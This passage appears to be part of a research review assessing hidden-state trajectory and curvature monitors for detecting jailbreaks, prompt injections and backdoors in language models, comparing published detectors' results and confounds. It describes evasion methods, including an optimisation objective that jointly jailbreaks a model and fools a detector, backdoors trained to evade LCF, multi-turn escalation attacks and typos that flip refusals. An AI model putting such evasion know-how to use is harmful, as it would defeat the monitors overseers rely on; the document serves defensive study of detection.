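TrajGuard uses 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions to estimate the centre and spread of each group in eight layers. Choosing those layers also requires examples of jailbreaks, because Liu and colleagues pick the ones in which jailbreaks stand out most. While the model writes its reply, the detector proceeds as follows:

1. At each new token, measure the distance from the hidden state to the harmless centre and subtract the distance to the malicious one.
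2. Average this difference over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers.
3. Blend the result with the previous score, so that a brief disturbance has little effect.
4. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the reply and ask a language model whether the text is harmful.
5. Stop the reply if the answer is yes. Otherwise reset the score and continue.

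In tests with 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open models, the average defence rate was 95 per cent and the false-positive rate was below 1.5 per cent. Both figures are for the whole system, including the judge, a language model that makes the final decision. The path score alone could have a much higher false-positive rate, because the judge can correct its false positives.

TrajGuard also relies on distance. Reversing the order of the eight tokens in a window would leave their average unchanged, although it could change the angles around the window's edges. The third step accounts for order only by giving recent positions more weight. The hidden states of jailbreak and harmless prompts overlap at the end of the prompt, so any monitor that reads only the context may fail to separate them by position, though they might still differ in curvature.

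Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy-based detector also follows a prompt token by token, but its path has only one number per token and no angles in hidden-state space.

### Paths through the layers

Most detectors described in terms of trajectories use layer trajectories. The idea predates the recent work on jailbreaks. In 2023, Jelenić and colleagues proposed a measure of *between-layer smoothness* for text classifiers. It estimates how much a layer's output would change if its input changed slightly, which they expected to be greater for off-distribution inputs. In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced *embedding-trajectory volatility* for mathematical reasoning. They measured the hidden state's distance from normal examples at each layer, then averaged the change in that distance from one layer to the next. Neither score measures the angle between steps. For example, a path that turned at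 every layer but stayed at a constant distance from the normal examples would have zero volatility.

#### Progress along a learned direction

HERALD does include a feature called curvature. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *HERALD*, take the hidden state $h_\ell$ of a prompt's last token at every layer. For each layer they use labelled examples to find the direction $v_\ell$ that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The cosine between the two,

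$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{|h_\ell|\,|v_\ell|}$$

gives one number per layer. Seven features summarise the sequence, including its final value, its mean, how steadily it rises and the first layer at which it becomes unusually high. The curvature feature describes how smoothly the values change. A small neural network then classifies the prompt.

The effect of each feature can be seen in the F1 scores, averaged over the benchmarks, as Mohammad and Bayazıt added the features one after another:

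| Features used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Plus mean, total rise and steadiness | 85.9 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Plus curvature | 86.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| All features | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Curvature adds 0.2 or 0.3 points, less than the 0.5 that Mohammad and Bayazıt treat as statistically significant. It might have added more if it had come earlier in the sequence, since the features overlap. But the final value alone, which contains no information about the path's shape, comes within 2 points of the full system. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with random ones, the scores fell to between 77 and 80. The system's performance therefore depends mostly on the learned directions.

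Each $p_\ell$ uses a different direction $v_\ell$, so a jump from one layer to the next can come from a change in $v_\ell$ as well as from movement of the hidden state. This feature therefore doesn't measure the bending of a layer trajectory.

Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that the values rise steadily through the layers for harmful prompts and stay flat or oscillate for harmless ones. The rise was especially steady for jailbreaks, beginning at around layer 7. This pattern also runs against the idea that attacks have irregular paths. On this measure, a monitor that flagged the less regular sequences would tend to flag the harmless prompts.

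HERALD did best on a benchmark of adversarial jailbreaks, where its F1 with OLMo2-7B was 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best of four standalone safety classifiers. It did worse than the best of those classifiers on two benchmarks, by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation data. Because HERALD reads only the last token, text added after the request can weaken it. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end lowered its F1 on one benchmark from 86.3 to 81.5.

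#### Distance from normal updates

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF) needs no labelled attacks, which makes it the closest of these methods to the scheme proposed for curvature. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, take the last token of the prompt and compute the update from each layer to the next, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$. From 200 normal examples they learn the mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of every coordinate of the update. The score for one layer is then

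$$s_\ell = \left|\frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right|$$

where the division is coordinate by coordinate. Suppose one coordinate normally changes by 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another also changes by 2.0 but with a standard deviation of 5. A change of 2.5 contributes five standard deviations in the first coordinate and only a tenth of one in the second. The method therefore gives most weight to movement in directions that are usually quiet. It then combines the scores from all layers, allowing for the fact that neighbouring layers tend to be high or low together.

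LCF measures the distance between each update and the normal update at the same layer. It doesn't compare an update with the one before it. If normal prompts always turn sharply between layers 10 and 11, a straight path there would raise the score. On one model, Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals for detecting *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger in the input. LCF's distance separated triggered from normal inputs better than the other signals, including a cosine similarity.

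The detection rates for jailbreaks depend heavily on the model and the kind of prompt:

| Prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" templates | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised strings of characters | 66% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
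| Normal instructions (false positives) | 13% | 17% | 17% | 22% |

A service with a million harmless requests a day would get between 130,000 and 220,000 false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and attribute the excess to chance variation in a sample of 200. But chance should produce errors in both directions, and all four rates are above the target. One likely contributor is that the normal examples used to set the threshold were also used to estimate $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$, so they look slightly more normal than new prompts. The method holds out each example only when it combines the layers.

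Min and colleagues also report that a threshold based on general instructions doesn't transfer to emails or questions about code. A service therefore needs normal examples from its own traffic to set the threshold, and a curvature monitor would need them too.

The prompt-injection test compared emails and coding questions with copies that contained a planted instruction. After calibration on normal examples of the same kind, LCF detected all the planted text instructions, with false-positive rates of 13 to 19 per cent. It was less reliable for code planted among other code, detecting 43 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 100 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. In the published examples, the planted text begins with a label in capitals that announces an instruction to the assistant, so the result is weak evidence that LCF would detect instructions in ordinary language. Longer insertions did not produce larger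 increases in the score, which is evidence against a simple length effect. But only the attacks contained insertions. Adding a harmless insertion with the same label to normal texts would have shown whether the detector responds to the instruction or to the interruption.

The location of the high scores within the network raises a similar doubt about the jailbreak results. Templates and optimised strings produced their largest deviations in the first few layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to unusual patterns of tokens. Hoffend (2025), who found that jailbreaks and plain harmful requests follow different layer paths in Llama-3.1-70B, points out that jailbreaks also differ in structure and may contain role play, imitation system tags and extra text around the request. An unusual path might reflect those features rather than harm. The same objection applies to Saghir's layer-path score,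 which does include changes of direction. Re-tests with matched lengths can remove only part of the problem.

#### Changing neighbours

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the idea that a harmless prompt stays near other harmless prompts throughout the network. A jailbreak starts near the harmful request it was built from, then moves towards the harmless prompts, which is how it avoids a refusal.

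At each layer, MTK ranks stored harmless and harmful requests by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. If ten harmful requests are closer than any harmless one, the first recorded rank is 11. An outlier detector trained on the rank sequences of harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences. The method needs no jailbreaks for training, but it uses known harmful requests as reference points.

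MTK responds to changes in a path's neighbours, so it too measures distance. A path can bend sharply without passing any stored example, or run straight from harmful neighbours to harmless ones. The ranks do follow the order in which neighbours change through the layers, so MTK uses more than the path's final position.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on Llama2-7B, MTK caught 95 per cent of jailbreaks while flagging 5 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2 per cent of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Its mean AUROC over ten kinds of attack was 0.94. A detector with that AUROC would ordinarily catch about 70 per cent of attacks at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The independent comparison by Tehabsim and colleagues was less favourable to MTK, which raised many more false alarms than intended on prompts from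 real users.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the detector works. The attacker searches for a string of characters $S$ that minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{jailbreak}}(S) + \lambda\,L_{\text{evasion}}(S)$$

where the first term is low when the model starts to comply, the second is low when the detector sees nothing wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Against a detector that compares hidden states with a fixed "refusal" direction, this attack both succeeded and escaped detection 78 per cent of the time in Llama-2 and 90 per cent in Vicuna. MTK still caught 85 per cent of the attacks aimed at it in Vicuna. One reason may be that ranks change in jumps, which gives the attacker's software little guidance about which small change would help.

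A curvature monitor would lack that protection. The average angle changes smoothly with the hidden states, so an attacker with access to the model could use it directly as the evasion term. King and colleagues showed that this quantity can be optimised by using penalties in training, but those penalties changed the model's weights, and an attacker can change only the text. Min and colleagues found some benefit from monitoring many layers at once. They trained backdoors to evade LCF. Under moderate evasion pressure, a single-layer version of the detector missed 97 per cent of inputs with one kind of trigger, while the full version missed 15.5 per cent. Under stronger pressure, another kind of backdoor escaped the full version 76.5 per cent of the time. They did not test jailbreaks or injections written to evade LCF.

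### Conversations and the number of turns

A detector that tracks a model's hidden states across a conversation might catch attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. *Latent Adversarial Detection* uses the total length of the path these states take from turn to turn. Its detection rate was 93.8 per cent on synthetic conversations but much lower on real ones.

Total length has a weakness, since each additional turn adds another step. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how large this effect can be, using 7,525 conversations they generated with Crescendo, a method in which an attacking model gradually escalates its requests and backtracks when refused. They turned each message into a vector with one of two text encoders outside the attacked model. One counts informative words, and the other is a language model trained to represent meaning.

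Simple classifiers predicted whether the attack had succeeded, with an AUROC of 0.991, using each path's total length, the straight-line distance between its ends, its average step and several other measures. None of these measures is the angle between successive steps. The closest is "circularity", which is how much the path's distance from its centre varies.

Nearly all of that came from the number of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar allowed each attack at most eight turns. Failed attacks used all eight, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Each turn has two messages, so an eight-turn conversation has 15 steps between messages and a three-turn one has five. If all steps were equally long, the eight-turn path would be three times as long as the three-turn path, whatever their shapes. Removing the turn count from the features made no difference, because path length acted as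 a proxy for it.

The researchers then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30 per cent of the conversations that the classifiers marked as successful attacks were successful, compared with 22 per cent of all conversations in this group. The most useful remaining features included the timing of unusual values and the longest run in which a coordinate kept falling, but circularity did not contribute reliably.

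Even this weaker result may overstate how well the path predicts success. Some attacks must have succeeded in the sixth turn, so their shortened conversations still include the harmful reply. Dropping the sixth turn lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.67 in one configuration. Performance stayed above chance with as few as two turns, which suggests that some of the signal appears before the attack succeeds.

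The cut to six turns also leaves out most of the successful attacks, keeping only about 640 of roughly 5,240. The result therefore applies to unusually slow successes, and a monitor that waited for six turns would be too late for nearly nine in ten successful attacks.

PsychoPass has a more basic limitation as a detector, because all its conversations are attacks. It can help predict which attacks will work, but it provides no evidence that attacks can be distinguished from ordinary conversations. A tutoring session or a negotiation might also move steadily in one direction. Turn count could also distort a comparison between attacks and ordinary conversations, both for PsychoPass and for any other score that adds up movement across turns, including the cumulative drift that Das and Fioretto track.

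### The detectors side by side

The table leaves out the two older layer measures and *Latent Adversarial Detection*. "Position" in the third column means the score depends on where the hidden states lie.

| Detector | Path | What does the work | Labelled attacks needed? | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurvaLID | Word vectors in a separate network | Local dimension, with some help from an angle weighted by vector length | Yes, but a weaker version needs none | Accuracy 0.992, or about 0.91 without attack examples | It may recognise datasets, languages or topics |
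| Hidden Markov models | Token trajectory of the prompt | Position | Harmful requests, but no jailbreaks | Caught 90–95% of the jailbreaks that a probe had missed | It may respond to harmful subjects in general |
| TrajGuard | Token trajectory of the reply | Position, followed by a language model's judgement | Harmful requests, and jailbreaks to choose the layers | 95% defence rate, under 1.5% false positives | The path score's own error rate may be much higher |
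| HERALD | Layer trajectory | A learned direction | Harmful prompts | Average F1 of 84.7 to 89.3 | Curvature adds only 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| LCF | Layer trajectory | Distance from normal updates | No | Caught 62–100% of jailbreaks | 13–22% false positives, and possible sensitivity to format |
| MTK | Layer trajectory | Changes in nearest neighbours | Harmful requests, but no jailbreaks | Caught 95% at 5% false positives | Many more false alarms on real users' prompts |
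| PsychoPass | Conversation trajectory in separate encoders | Number of turns | Successful and failed attacks | AUROC 0.991, or 0.65–0.70 with equal turns | No harmless conversations in the test |

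## Controlled re-tests and harmless causes of bending

A detector can do well for reasons unrelated to attacks, for example because the attacks in its test set are longer than the normal inputs. Saghir re-tested several layer-path scores with length held roughly constant. Saghir also checked whether the inputs with the most unusual scores are the anomalous ones, which detection papers often assume.

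### Nine features and one distance

Saghir summarises each input with nine numbers. Five of them come from the cosine between a token's hidden states at adjacent layers, averaged over all $T$ tokens except the last:

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\left(h_\ell^{(t)},\, h_{\ell+1}^{(t)}\right)$$

Four of these features describe changes of direction through the network. They are the average of $c_\ell$ over the layers, its minimum, the average of $1-c_\ell$ in the last third of the layers, and the ratio of that average to the same average in the first third. The fifth is the value of $c_\ell$ about a sixth of the way through the layers. Two more features describe how the spread of the tokens' hidden states changes from layer to layer. The last two compare the outputs of attention with those of the feed-forward networks, one by direction and one by size.

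The direction features compare hidden states rather than the steps between them, as CurvaLID's angle between word vectors does. They can therefore indicate a turn even where the layer trajectory is straight.

The detector standardises the nine features using its reference set of normal examples, so that an input becomes a point $z$, and scores the point by its distance from the reference average $\mu$:

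$$s = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top P\,(z-\mu)}$$

The matrix $P$ comes from the variances and correlations of the reference examples. It gives extra weight to departures in combinations of features that normally vary little. Saghir counts a larger distance as more anomalous, whatever the results.

Saghir used labelled development data earlier to choose the features, starting with 21 candidates and removing them one at a time to find the set that best separated normal from anomalous texts in either direction. This biases the development results somewhat in the features' favour, so the results on new data matter more.

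### Matching for length

To match for length, Saghir sorted the texts into about ten groups by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each group. In the unmatched data, spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as normal text messages, and jailbreaks were 3.3 times as long as normal prompts. After matching, both ratios were close to 1.

The table gives AUROCs for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the development data. The first three scores are adaptations of published methods.

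| Score | Jailbreaks, all lengths | Jailbreaks, matched | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of hidden states and drift between layers | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| Distance from normal text embeddings | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Volatility between layers | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Distance in the nine features | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The score in the first row seemed to detect spam very well until the spam and normal messages had similar lengths. The volatility score, adapted from Wang and colleagues' method for mathematical reasoning, improved greatly under the same control, so comparing the two without it would have led to choosing the wrong method.

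Vectors with very large norms could explain why the first score depends on text length. One of the score's two components is the average distance of a text's hidden states from their mean. If one token's vector has a norm $M$ that is much larger than all the others, this average is about $2M/n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, so doubling the text length halves it. Low spread counts as anomalous, so longer texts would look anomalous whatever they contained. Saghir doesn't test this explanation.

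Matching kept only 30 per cent of the spam data and 43 per cent of the jailbreak data, so the matched results apply to lengths that both groups share. Part of each change in the table may come from dropping unusual texts.

Average token curvature would need the same control. In short texts, a very long vector at the first token can lower the mean angle by several degrees. The mean for a longer text also covers more angles, so it varies less from text to text. If attacks are longer than normal prompts, their curvature scores will therefore tend to be less spread out than those of normal prompts.

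### Useful features with a backward ranking

On held-out tweets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the nine features separated hate speech from other tweets with a matched AUROC of 0.644. The distance score, using the same features on the same tweets, had an AUROC of 0.444, which means that hate speech scored as slightly more normal than other tweets. For toxic messages to a chatbot, the AUROC was 0.656 for the classifier and 0.457 for the distance score.

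The features therefore carry information about the anomalies, but distance from normal is the wrong way to read it. To see how this can happen, take a single feature $x$ and a group of texts whose average is $m$. Each text's departure from the reference average has two parts:

$$x-\mu = (x-m) + (m-\mu)$$

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term, $2(x-m)(m-\mu)$. The cross term averages to zero over the group, since departures from a group's own average cancel. This leaves

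$$\text{average of }(x-\mu)^2 = (m-\mu)^2 + \text{average of }(x-m)^2$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the reference, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around that centre. The same split holds for all nine features together, with $P$ as the weights.

To illustrate this with curvature, using invented figures, suppose four normal texts have average angles of 104, 108, 112 and 116 degrees, and four anomalous texts have 110, 112, 112 and 114. The normal average is 110 and the anomalous average is 112, so the anomalies are more curved on average. The normal texts' average squared distance from 110 is 20, all of it from their spread. For the anomalies it is 6, with 4 from the difference between the two averages and 2 from their spread. A monitor that scored texts by their distance from 110 would have an AUROC of 0.25.

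A monitor that flagged only high curvature would have a higher AUROC on the same texts, at 0.63. But at a threshold of 115 degrees, it would flag one normal text and none of the anomalies. Anomalies with similar curvatures are hard to catch with any high threshold, even if their average curvature is higher than that of normal texts.

In the held-out hate speech data, the position of the anomalies' centre raised their average squared distance by 0.38 relative to normal tweets, but their tighter spread lowered it by 2.08. Spam had a much more distant centre and a wider spread, so the distance score ranked it correctly.

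An average of squared distances doesn't determine the AUROC, which depends on comparisons between individual texts. Saghir tested the effect of spread by moving each anomalous point towards or away from its group's centre until the two groups had equal spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic messages, but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam. Spread contributes to the reversals, but the adjustment isn't useful as a remedy because it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous and made spam detection worse.

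### How far the reversal extends

Saghir then fixed the features, the reference data and the scoring rule before extracting features from two new test sets. One was Civil Comments, a collection of public comments with toxicity ratings, and the other contained ironic and non-ironic tweets. The table shows the results for both sets alongside those for held-out data from the original four tasks and an earlier test on prompt injection, all matched for length.

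| Anomalous texts | AUROC | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.396–0.474 |
| Hate speech, held out | 0.444 | 0.405–0.492 |
| Toxic chatbot messages, held out | 0.457 | 0.374–0.540 |
| Toxic Civil Comments | 0.467 | 0.448–0.487 |
| Jailbreaks, held out | 0.657 | 0.488–0.853 |
| Prompt injections | 0.711 | 0.641–0.779 |
| Spam, held out | 0.742 | 0.664–0.796 |

The reversal on Civil Comments is small, and a preliminary run on that collection's validation data was inconclusive. Irony is a useful case because it is not an attack. The centre of the ironic tweets was again further from the reference, but the tweets were more tightly grouped. A classifier trained with labels reached 0.614 on the same features.

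The distance score was above chance in five of ten other evaluations, including the one on prompt injection, and inconclusive in the other five, so reversal isn't the rule. On the original four tasks, the pattern held in 19 of 20 combinations of task and model, with five models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the score was at chance in the remaining one.

The good results on jailbreaks warrant caution because the AUROC fell from 0.850 on development data to 0.657 on held-out data, where matching left only 18 jailbreaks and 18 normal prompts. Replacing the weighting matrix with ordinary distance gave a held-out AUROC of 0.421. In the development data, removing the two features that compare attention with the feed-forward networks cut the AUROC to 0.627, although a smaller feature set without those two reached 0.774. Saghir also points out that the jailbreaks and normal prompts come from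 different collections, a difference that length matching can't remove.

These results show why the direction of a score has to be chosen in advance. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556, so a researcher who picks the better direction after seeing the test labels can never report a result below 0.5. With 18 texts in each group, this practice would give an uninformative score an average of about 0.58. A developer can legitimately choose the direction using separate labelled data. When Saghir did so, the average over the four held-out tasks rose from 0.575 to 0.625, but the detector then needed examples of the anomalies.

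Simpler scores often did as well as the nine path features. On the development data, spam was more predictable than normal messages, so perplexity tended to rank it as less anomalous, with an AUROC of 0.30. The path features scored 0.87 on the same comparison, which suggests that they measure something other than surprisal. But an average of the last layer's hidden states, scored by its distance from the nearest normal examples, reached 0.93. It also beat the path features on all six datasets in which the anomaly was a change of topic or of the user's request. The exception was jailbreaks, where the path features scored 0.85, perplexity 0.76 and the last-layer average 0.68.

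### Ordinary typos

Suresh and colleagues used typos as a graded form of off-distribution text. Typos are also among the most common harmless anomalies in a deployed service. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, cite an estimate that more than 40 per cent of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors.

One experiment replaced a single letter of a word with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard and compared the hidden states of the clean and altered text at the same position. It used 100 prompts, three models of up to roughly 8 billion parameters, and only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the altered token, the hidden state rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. The effect faded quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was below 15 per cent of its initial size about ten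 tokens later.

Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a blog post about the study, compares this with the 34.6 degrees between unrelated prompts and concludes that a typo moves the representation further than a change of meaning does. The comparison is uneven because the 34.6 degrees appears to come from the token that ends the user's message, which is identical in every prompt, whereas a typo changes the token being measured. Replacing a word with a correctly spelt synonym might rotate the hidden state just as much.

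The consequences for a probe are clearer. David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets to recognise malicious requests from the last token of the user's message. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, such as adding a typo to the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent, while the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The edits seldom changed how the models interpreted the request, according to a language model that compared their replies to the original and edited prompts.

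The damage depends on where the probe reads. Most of these edits fall near the end of the message, and probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. But when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while one that read only the last token lost 6.9. Another remedy was to add a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and apply the probe at the end of that passage, where the effect of the edits has mostly faded. The probe then caught 98.7 per cent of malicious prompts with the edits and 99.3 per cent without them.

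David and colleagues didn't measure token curvature, so any effect on it has to be inferred. Suppose neighbouring hidden states are equally long and 60 degrees apart, so that each step is as long as the vectors. Rotating one hidden state by 50 degrees then moves it by 0.85 steps. If the path normally turns by 110 degrees and the state moves at right angles to the steps around it, the three angles that involve it become about 105, 128 and 105 degrees. Their mean rises by nearly 3 degrees, but the mean of a sentence with twelve angles rises by only 0.7 degrees, much less than the normal variation between sentences.

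Typos in every second token would have a larger effect. Under the same assumptions, and ignoring each typo's effect on later tokens, the mean angle would rise from 110 to about 115 degrees. That increase is roughly one standard deviation for ordinary sentences in GPT-2 XL, and is larger than most of the attacks considered so far would need to produce to be noticed. A hastily typed message with many typos could therefore look more suspicious than a carefully typed attack.

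The real effect of a typo on curvature could be smaller or larger, because a rotation measures how far a hidden state has moved, and the path bends only if the state has moved away from its neighbours. Many real typos also split a word into several tokens, which adds new angles to the path. Taking the reading after a fixed passage wouldn't help a curvature monitor, since the path it measures would still include the angles around the typo.

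Typos aren't always harmless. When every second word contained a typo, Llama-3.1-8B switched from refusing to complying in 20 per cent of the malicious test cases. A monitor that flagged heavily misspelt text would catch some of these cases, but a spelling checker could do the same.

### Sentence endings, changes of direction and hard questions

Well-written text also bends the path in regular ways. Measurements by He and colleagues showed that token trajectories bend before a sentence ends and straighten on its last word. They also found that layer trajectories straighten on the last word, with updates from successive layers pointing in more similar directions than on the surrounding words.

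The study also tested how much knowing that a word ends a sentence improves predictions of curvature and surprisal, after controlling for the word's grammatical role and its fit with the preceding words. It greatly improved predictions of both kinds of curvature but added little for surprisal. A monitor that corrected curvature for surprisal would therefore still respond to sentence boundaries. The study tested only one model on English stories, and it didn't test changes of topic.

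Some engineers already treat bends as a sign of a natural transition. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) describes a method for shrinking the stored data that a model consults when it attends to earlier tokens. To divide a context into segments, the method compares the average hidden states before and after a token to see whether they indicate a change of direction. It combines several layers and window sizes because a single measurement is noisy, and it adds a second signal because some transitions don't bend the path equally at every layer. The method assumes that ordinary contexts contain useful bends, but it doesn't establish how often they occur.

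Not every change of course in a text has this effect. In Barenholtz's analysis of ordinary stories, words such as "then", "however" and "now" were often surprising but stayed close to the extrapolated path. But in sentences that mislead the reader about their grammar, extrapolation error at the word that resolves the ambiguity was much higher than in versions with an extra word that prevents the misreading, even though both versions are harmless and mean the same thing.

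Difficult questions may bend the layer trajectory. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) averaged the hidden states of each prompt's tokens at every layer and measured the angle between successive layer-to-layer steps. The table shows their results converted from radians.

| Type of prompt | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
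| Small variations in wording | 18° | 17° | 15° |
| Reasoning in several steps | 45° | 48° | 41° |

Prompts that asked for an analogy fell in between, at 31 to 35 degrees. Pandey and colleagues suggest that layer curvature could identify inputs that require complex reasoning. If so, a security monitor based on the same score would flag hard but legitimate questions.

This is weak evidence. Each group has only 30 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, the largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and Pandey and colleagues don't report matching the groups for length. In a shorter prompt, a very long vector at the first token has more weight in the average, which could affect the angles. The difference between groups nearly vanished in untrained networks, but very long vectors also appear only with training, so this comparison doesn't rule them out as the cause. The caption of a figure on ambiguous words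 refers to "mock data", which raises doubts about how the numbers were produced. The result also covers only layer trajectories. In the token trajectories that Gjølbye and colleagues measured, harder problems generally had more direct paths.

### Code, tables and less common languages

No published work seems to compare token curvature in ordinary prose with token curvature in computer code, tables or less common languages. This is a serious gap because general assistants routinely receive all three, and a monitor with a reference set of English prose might flag them constantly.

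For numbers, the closest evidence comes from *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which reports that the distances between hidden states are distorted where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. This happened in every type of model tested, and the paper attributes it to the format of the input, including how the tokeniser divides it. A column of figures that crosses such a boundary might therefore produce an uneven path, but nobody appears to have measured its angles.

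*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared hidden states for reasoning in English with those for other languages. Similarity to English was lower for languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Swahili, and also for Japanese. This would affect a detector based on position, but it doesn't predict curvature, because moving a whole path to another part of the space leaves every angle unchanged. Curvature would differ only if the steps from token to token were related to each other differently, which is plausible where a tokeniser built mostly for English splits words into many small pieces.

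### Minimum controls for a fair test

A test of curvature as a detector would need at least four controls.

1. **Matched length and source.** Normal and anomalous inputs should have similar numbers of tokens and come from the same collection. For planted text, the best comparison is the same document with a harmless insertion of equal length in the same place. The result should appear both with and without matching, along with the share of inputs that matching removed.

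2. **A direction fixed in advance.** Before seeing any test labels, the researcher should state whether high curvature, low curvature or distance from the normal average counts as suspicious. The same applies to the layer, the window length and the threshold. An AUROC below 0.5 is then a failure of the detector, even if a classifier with labels could use the same measurements.

3. **Harmless anomalies.** The test should include typos, code, tables, several languages, lists, quiz answers and difficult questions, with a separate false-positive rate for each. A single average could hide a monitor that flags almost every table. Few-shot prompts belong here too, since adding solved examples bent the path of Gemma 2's riddle answers.

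4. **Unseen types of attack.** Entire datasets and attack methods should be absent from everything used to design the detector. When David and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, the AUROC of their linear probe and four alternatives fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, before any typos. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the linear probe caught only 39 per cent of the malicious ones at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

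## Injected instructions in ordinary language

Prompt injection is the hardest case for a curvature monitor because an injected instruction can be an ordinary sentence that differs only in who wrote it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, argue that the source of an instruction matters, not its nature. By their definition, an assistant fails if it carries out even a harmless request from a document. The wording of an agent's step may not be enough to tell whether it is legitimate. *DriftNet* (2026) gives the example of an agent forwarding a document, which may be routine if the recipient is among the user's contacts and a data leak if not.

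*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts in which only the authority of a command changes. "Calculate 24 plus 76" follows "Execute this request" in one prompt and "Summarize this note" in another. The hidden states within the command can differ because they depend on the preceding words, but there is no obvious reason for their trajectory to curve more when the command is only part of a note.

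### Authority without bending

Authority could strongly affect the hidden states yet leave the curvature almost unchanged. Suppose that when a model treats a passage as data, it adds the same vector $u$ to the hidden state of every token in the passage. This shift changes only the steps into and out of the passage, so the angles within it stay the same. If $u$ is as long as a typical step and perpendicular to the steps around it, the two angles at each boundary fall from 110 to 104 degrees. The path becomes slightly straighter, although a linear probe could easily detect $u$.

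There is some evidence that models represent the source of a text in roughly this way. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical web text in tags for different roles, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Probes trained on this text could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning, with a fairly level plateau across its tokens. The figure was 83 per cent without any tags and 85 per cent when the tags labelled everything as the user's text. Style therefore mattered more than the label. (The plateau is only suggestive, because a probability near its ceiling can hide variation in the hidden states.)

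The same probes predicted which injections would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent for the injected text that scored least like a user's message to 70 per cent for the text that scored most like one. If the most dangerous injections have hidden states like those of normal user messages, a monitor that looks for abnormal states may be least able to detect them.

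### Injections written by a model

GPT-2 XL's continuations have straighter hidden-state trajectories than human-written ones. An injection written by a language model may therefore get a more normal score from a curvature monitor than the human-written email around it, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The gap in GPT-2 XL was only a few degrees, but even that could matter. Suppose an injection has 20 independent angles, each with a standard deviation of 15 degrees, as in the earlier calculation of window lengths. If its path is 3 degrees straighter than human text, its average angle is 0.9 standard errors below the human mean. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of human passages would flag about 0.06 per cent of such injections.

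The inference could fail because the monitored model's hidden-state trajectory might be less straight on another model's writing than on its own. It might also be less straight on an instruction unrelated to the rest of the email. Treating low curvature as suspicious wouldn't solve the problem either, because many people use language models to write legitimate emails.

### Before and after the document

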